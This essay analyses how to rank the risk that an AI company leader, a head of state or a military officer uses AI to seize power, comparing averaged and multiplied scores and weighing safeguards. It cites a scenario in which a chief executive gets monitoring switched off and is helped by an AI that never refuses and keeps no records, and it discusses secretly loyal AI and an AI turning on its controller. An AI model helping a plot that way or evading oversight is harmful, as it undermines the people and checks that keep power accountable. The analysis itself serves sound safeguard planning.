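*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in Transformer, says it is hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. This makes motive hard to score, because a government with either motive might have sent the same letter. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities, which points somewhat towards hostility. But disliking one company is very different from wanting to take over the country, so the letter alone shouldn't change a motive score much.

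The same event can also affect the company leader's score. Each fact still enters each actor's scores only once, so this isn't double counting. A company leader whose products the government can shut down in an afternoon has less opportunity than one whom nobody can restrain. However, the order barred only foreign nationals, so an American chief executive could still have used the models in private, where a plot would begin.

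### Founders' votes and a leader's access

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public seems at first to be a reason to rate its leader's opportunity higher. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Outside investors will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote, however many shares they buy.

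But no founder can use that share alone. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. A separate trust with five trustee seats elects a majority of the board. The chief executive owns only about 2% of the company, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*. The arrangement protects the founders from investors but does much less to protect a single leader from the other founders or the board, so it gives little reason to raise any one leader's score.

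A group of founders acting together would face fewer people able to object than one founder acting alone, but any member could refuse to take part or reveal the plot. An analyst who thinks such a plot is plausible should score the group as a separate actor instead of crediting one leader with every member's votes.

Shareholder votes may not matter much. In the scenario from the AI Futures Project, the chief executive never needs them. He needs access to certain databases and computing clusters, and some monitoring systems switched off for a while. He already holds many of the permissions, and a few submissive employees grant him the rest because he says he is secretly investigating insider threats. An AI model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of the conversation helps him plan this.

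Knowing whether a real company leader can single-handedly disable the monitoring would be more useful for scoring that leader's opportunity than knowing how many votes they control.

The scenario is much less help with motive, which it assumes. It also assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that other people can't reliably check what those goals are, and that one company has a commanding lead. The project's team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over. An analyst can't use this estimate as a motive score, because it already accounts for means and opportunity. The scenario's vividness is also no reason to raise the leader's motive score from 0.20 to 0.40, since that would double the product because of something the scenario assumed.

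The fictional chief executive at first wants to cure diseases and fix the climate, but he also likes being in control. He begins plotting when he expects the government to push him aside. An abrupt shutdown order might have a similar effect on a real leader by making the status quo look worse.

The risk of betrayal by the AI is also a deterrent. From the outside, an AI that is loyal to its chief executive looks just like one that is using him and will later turn on him. Anyone who thinks clearly about that risk has more to fear from an attempt, which lowers net motive, but somebody overconfident wouldn't be deterred.

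### One headquarters for the drones

The Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command affect the officer's means. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets out a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Such a new command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

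Putting many unmanned weapons under one officer could weaken the protection that comes from having to persuade other people. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that militaries should buy such systems from several suppliers. The new Autonomous Warfare Command would not necessarily violate the first recommendation. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each of the armed services will also set up its own component command, so there will be other officers between the commander and many of the machines. Human operators also remain responsible for ensuring that today's military AI acts legally, and they can refuse.

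If an analyst raises the officer's means from 0.80 to 0.90, the average rises to 0.600 and the officer moves further ahead, but the product rises only from 0.034 to 0.038. Under the product rule, additional means such as a fleet of drones add little to the score of an officer who almost certainly won't use them for a coup.

The drones may belong in the head of state's score rather than the officer's. The president is commander-in-chief and receives the Pentagon's nomination for commander. If the commander would obey the president even in a constitutional crisis, the drones add to the president's means. Raising those means from 0.50 to 0.60 would add 0.030 to the head of state's product, over seven times what the same increase adds to the officer's.

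If the two actors came into conflict, the drones couldn't obey both. An analyst who isn't sure whom the drones would obey should work out each case separately and weight it by its likelihood, instead of crediting each actor with the whole fleet.

### When AI raises more than means

Each change so far affects only one score. But stronger AI can also create openings and make an attempt look safer, so a company leader who pulls far ahead of every rival might score 0.95 for means, 0.40 for motive and 0.90 for opportunity. The average becomes 0.750 and the product 0.342. If the other actors' scores stay the same, the company leader now ranks first under both rules. The head of state still ranks above the company leader under the minimum rule, because their lowest scores are 0.50 and 0.40 respectively.

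Either improvement alone raises the leader's product above the head of state's 0.150. The product is 0.171 with the higher opportunity and 0.190 with the higher motive.

The other actors would probably gain strength too, however, since a head of state can demand advanced AI for the government and the army, and an officer may receive it as ordinary equipment. In one scenario, the head of state's scores for means, motive and opportunity move to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80, and the officer's to 0.90, 0.10 and 0.90. In another, all three actors gain strength but watch one another more closely, so opportunity falls to 0.45 for the company leader and 0.50 for the other two.

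| Situation | Order by average | Order by product |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | Officer 0.567, leader 0.550, head of state 0.533 | Head of state 0.150, leader 0.095, officer 0.034 |
| Only the company leader gains | Leader 0.750, officer 0.567, head of state 0.533 | Leader 0.342, head of state 0.150, officer 0.034 |
| All three gain | Leader 0.750, head of state 0.733, officer 0.633 | Head of state 0.384, leader 0.342, officer 0.081 |
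| All three gain and watch one another | Head of state 0.633, leader 0.600, officer 0.500 | Head of state 0.240, leader 0.171, officer 0.045 |

Averaging gives a different order in every row. The product always ranks the officer last, and it ranks the head of state first unless only the company leader gains.

That stability depends on the officer's low motive score. If it rose to 0.50 in the third row, the officer's product would be 0.405, the highest of the three. The head of state's lead in that row could also disappear, since a company leader with a motive score of 0.45 would tie.

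The second row depends on more specific assumptions than the third. The company would have to get so far ahead that a government with security agencies and the power to shut down models couldn't catch up or intervene. The AI Futures scenario has to assume a commanding lead for roughly this reason, and its chief executive acts before the government understands what his systems can do. The second row deserves less weight if you expect several companies to stay close together or the government to get the same systems quickly.

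### One leader or twenty officers

There is one head of state and a handful of leading AI companies, but there are many senior officers. The score sheet has one line for each role, and neither rule adjusts for how many people fill it, so an officer's average is 0.567 whether the country has two such officers or two hundred.

Probabilities can account for the number of actors in each class. Suppose that over some period a company leader has a 10% chance of seizing power and each of twenty officers has a 1% chance. If the officers act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. The officers as a class are then more dangerous than the leader, although each one is only a tenth as dangerous.

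Independence is a strong assumption for officers, who share training, loyalties and a chain of command. Suppose the twenty officers try to seize power only in a national crisis, which has a 10% chance of happening, and that each then has a 10% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Each officer's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 10% of about 88%, or roughly 9%, slightly below the leader's. If all twenty would act together or not at all, that chance would be only 1%.

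The 10% for company leaders might also be the combined chance for the whole class. In that case, if only a company with a commanding lead could support a seizure, and five companies were equally likely to get that lead, each of their leaders would have a 2% chance.

The right figure to use depends on the decision. A government with one team of inspectors that can follow one person closely should send them to the leader with the 10% chance rather than to any single officer. But if the government is choosing between two equally effective technical rules, one covering every officer's AI systems and the other covering a single company, the military rule would prevent more seizures with twenty independent officers.

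### Which factor to attack

The two rules also imply different safeguards. Under the product rule, removing any one factor reduces the score to zero, so a government can choose whichever is easiest to remove. For example, it doesn't have to take away an officer's tanks if it can ensure that they could never reach parliament.

Under averaging, by contrast, the officer's score would stay high even if the government somehow removed the last trace of motive. The army and the crisis would still count, so the average would fall only from 0.567 to 0.550, level with the company leader's. An analyst who averages will therefore tend to recommend watching whoever has the greatest means, since loyalty lowers the score so little.

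Most real safeguards reduce a factor without removing it. Halving any one of the company leader's scores halves the product, so the best choice is the score that is easiest to halve. Under averaging, halving means would lower the overall score by 0.158, but halving motive would lower it by only 0.033. Averaging therefore favours restricting computing power or breaking up the company, though both would disrupt the large amount of useful work that the same systems do.

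Reducing opportunity is often easier. The AI Futures Project suggests giving the chief executive only the access the job requires, having several people authorise sensitive changes, and ensuring that no one person or AI understands the whole monitoring system. These rules would cover all the company's AI. The project thinks a suitably concerned government should be able to stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing the wrong goals.

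Multiplying the factors can overstate or understate how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A government that blocks one route has not removed a factor if other routes remain, since a leader who can't get a secretly loyal AI past the auditors may try hacking instead. A smaller opportunity can also weaken motive, because some people would seize power only if it looked easy. Halving the company leader's opportunity lowers the product from 0.095 to 0.048, but if motive also falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the product is 0.036.

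A powerful leader might also remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues answer that one person could not remove some of them, such as government oversight of a company or terms of service that the developer enforces technically. Technical enforcement is especially relevant to a head of state, who could ignore a contract more easily than get around a technical restriction.

### Safeguards that help another actor

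A safeguard against one actor can strengthen another. Rose Hadshar described this concern as "shifting probability mass around" in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Government oversight of AI companies might make a company coup less likely but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Audits for secret loyalties have a similar drawback. A well-meaning company might have hidden a way to deactivate its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power, and a thorough audit would find and remove it.

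The two rules can disagree about whether a safeguard is worth having. For example, a new inspection agency might halve the company leader's opportunity, from 0.50 to 0.25, but give the head of state enough influence over AI to raise their opportunity from 0.60 to 0.80.

| | Company leader's score | Head of state's score | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Falls by 0.083 | Rises by 0.067 | Falls by 0.017 |
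| Product | Falls by 0.048 | Rises by 0.050 | Rises by 0.003 |

Adding two actors' scores gives only a rough measure of total danger, and the totals barely change. Still, the agency looks beneficial under averaging but not under multiplication. Averaging gives a point of opportunity the same weight whoever has it, while the product rule gives it more weight when the actor has greater means and motive. Here the head of state's means and motive multiply to 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the company leader.

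A country is in more danger if people who don't want power lose an opportunity to seize it and people who do want power gain one. The product handles this case more sensibly than the trade-off.

The same problem arose in practice in June 2026. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The government then acted without published standards. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and allow the courts to review the decision and Congress to overrule it. Conditions like these would keep most of the check on companies while giving the head of state less opportunity to seize power.

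Hadshar doesn't think there is a robust answer to whether governments or companies deserve more trust, and currently leans towards measures that help against several kinds of threat. One is to make sure that legislators, judges and investigative journalists, not only the executive, can use the best AI. This should make it harder for anyone to gain an advantage in secret. But a tool that helps the public coordinate could also help plotters.

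Drawing up a ranking may have side effects. Hadshar warns in the earlier article on power concentration that publicity can give ambitious people ideas. It can also start a scramble if everyone thinks others are about to seize power and tries to act first. A detailed plan for a particular company leader or general is more useful to a plotter than a broad rule about who may change an AI system.

### Dropping somebody who matters

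Any ranking used to decide whom to watch will leave out somebody who later seizes power and include people who never would. The motive cut-off of 0.1 makes such omissions more likely, because the motive score is the one analysts know least about.

One check is to give each actor's motive a plausible range, for example 0.01 to 0.30 for the officer, 0.05 to 0.50 for the company leader and 0.30 to 0.70 for the head of state.

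| Role | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leader | 0.500 to 0.650 | 0.024 to 0.238 |
| Head of state | 0.467 to 0.600 | 0.090 to 0.210 |
| Senior military officer | 0.553 to 0.650 | 0.007 to 0.204 |

All three ranges overlap under both rules, so the officer could be the most or the least dangerous of the three. An analyst who wants a cut-off should therefore drop people only if the top of their range, which reflects a pessimistic guess about their motive, falls below it. The officer, who scores up to 0.30, would stay on the list.

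How cautious to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a person seizes power if nobody watches, s the share of that chance that watching would remove, D the damage from a seizure, and K the cost of watching, including the harm to somebody who has done nothing wrong. Watching is worthwhile when

p × s × D > K

If a seizure is 1,000 times as bad as having to watch one person, and watching halves the chance of it, then watching someone is justified when their chance of seizing power, p, is above 0.2%. An officer with a 1% chance is well above that threshold, but the original cut-off would have removed them. The harm from a seizure could also last a very long time, which is a reason to accept many needless inspections to avoid one disastrous omission.

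K can also be large. Close surveillance may offend loyal officers and leave them with a grievance, and it gives power to whoever runs it. If watching all twenty independent officers halved each one's chance of a seizure, the chance for the class would fall from about 18% to a little under 10%. But if the head of state used the programme to replace officers who would have refused an illegal order, and so became ten percentage points more likely to seize power, the country would be less safe than without the surveillance.

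A government can closely watch only the few actors near the top of the list and cover everyone else with rules that don't single anyone out. For example, it could require two people from different institutions to consent to any change in the orders that military AI will obey. This rule restrains an officer whose motive is 0.30 as well as one whose motive is 0.01, so the government doesn't need to know which officer has the stronger motive.
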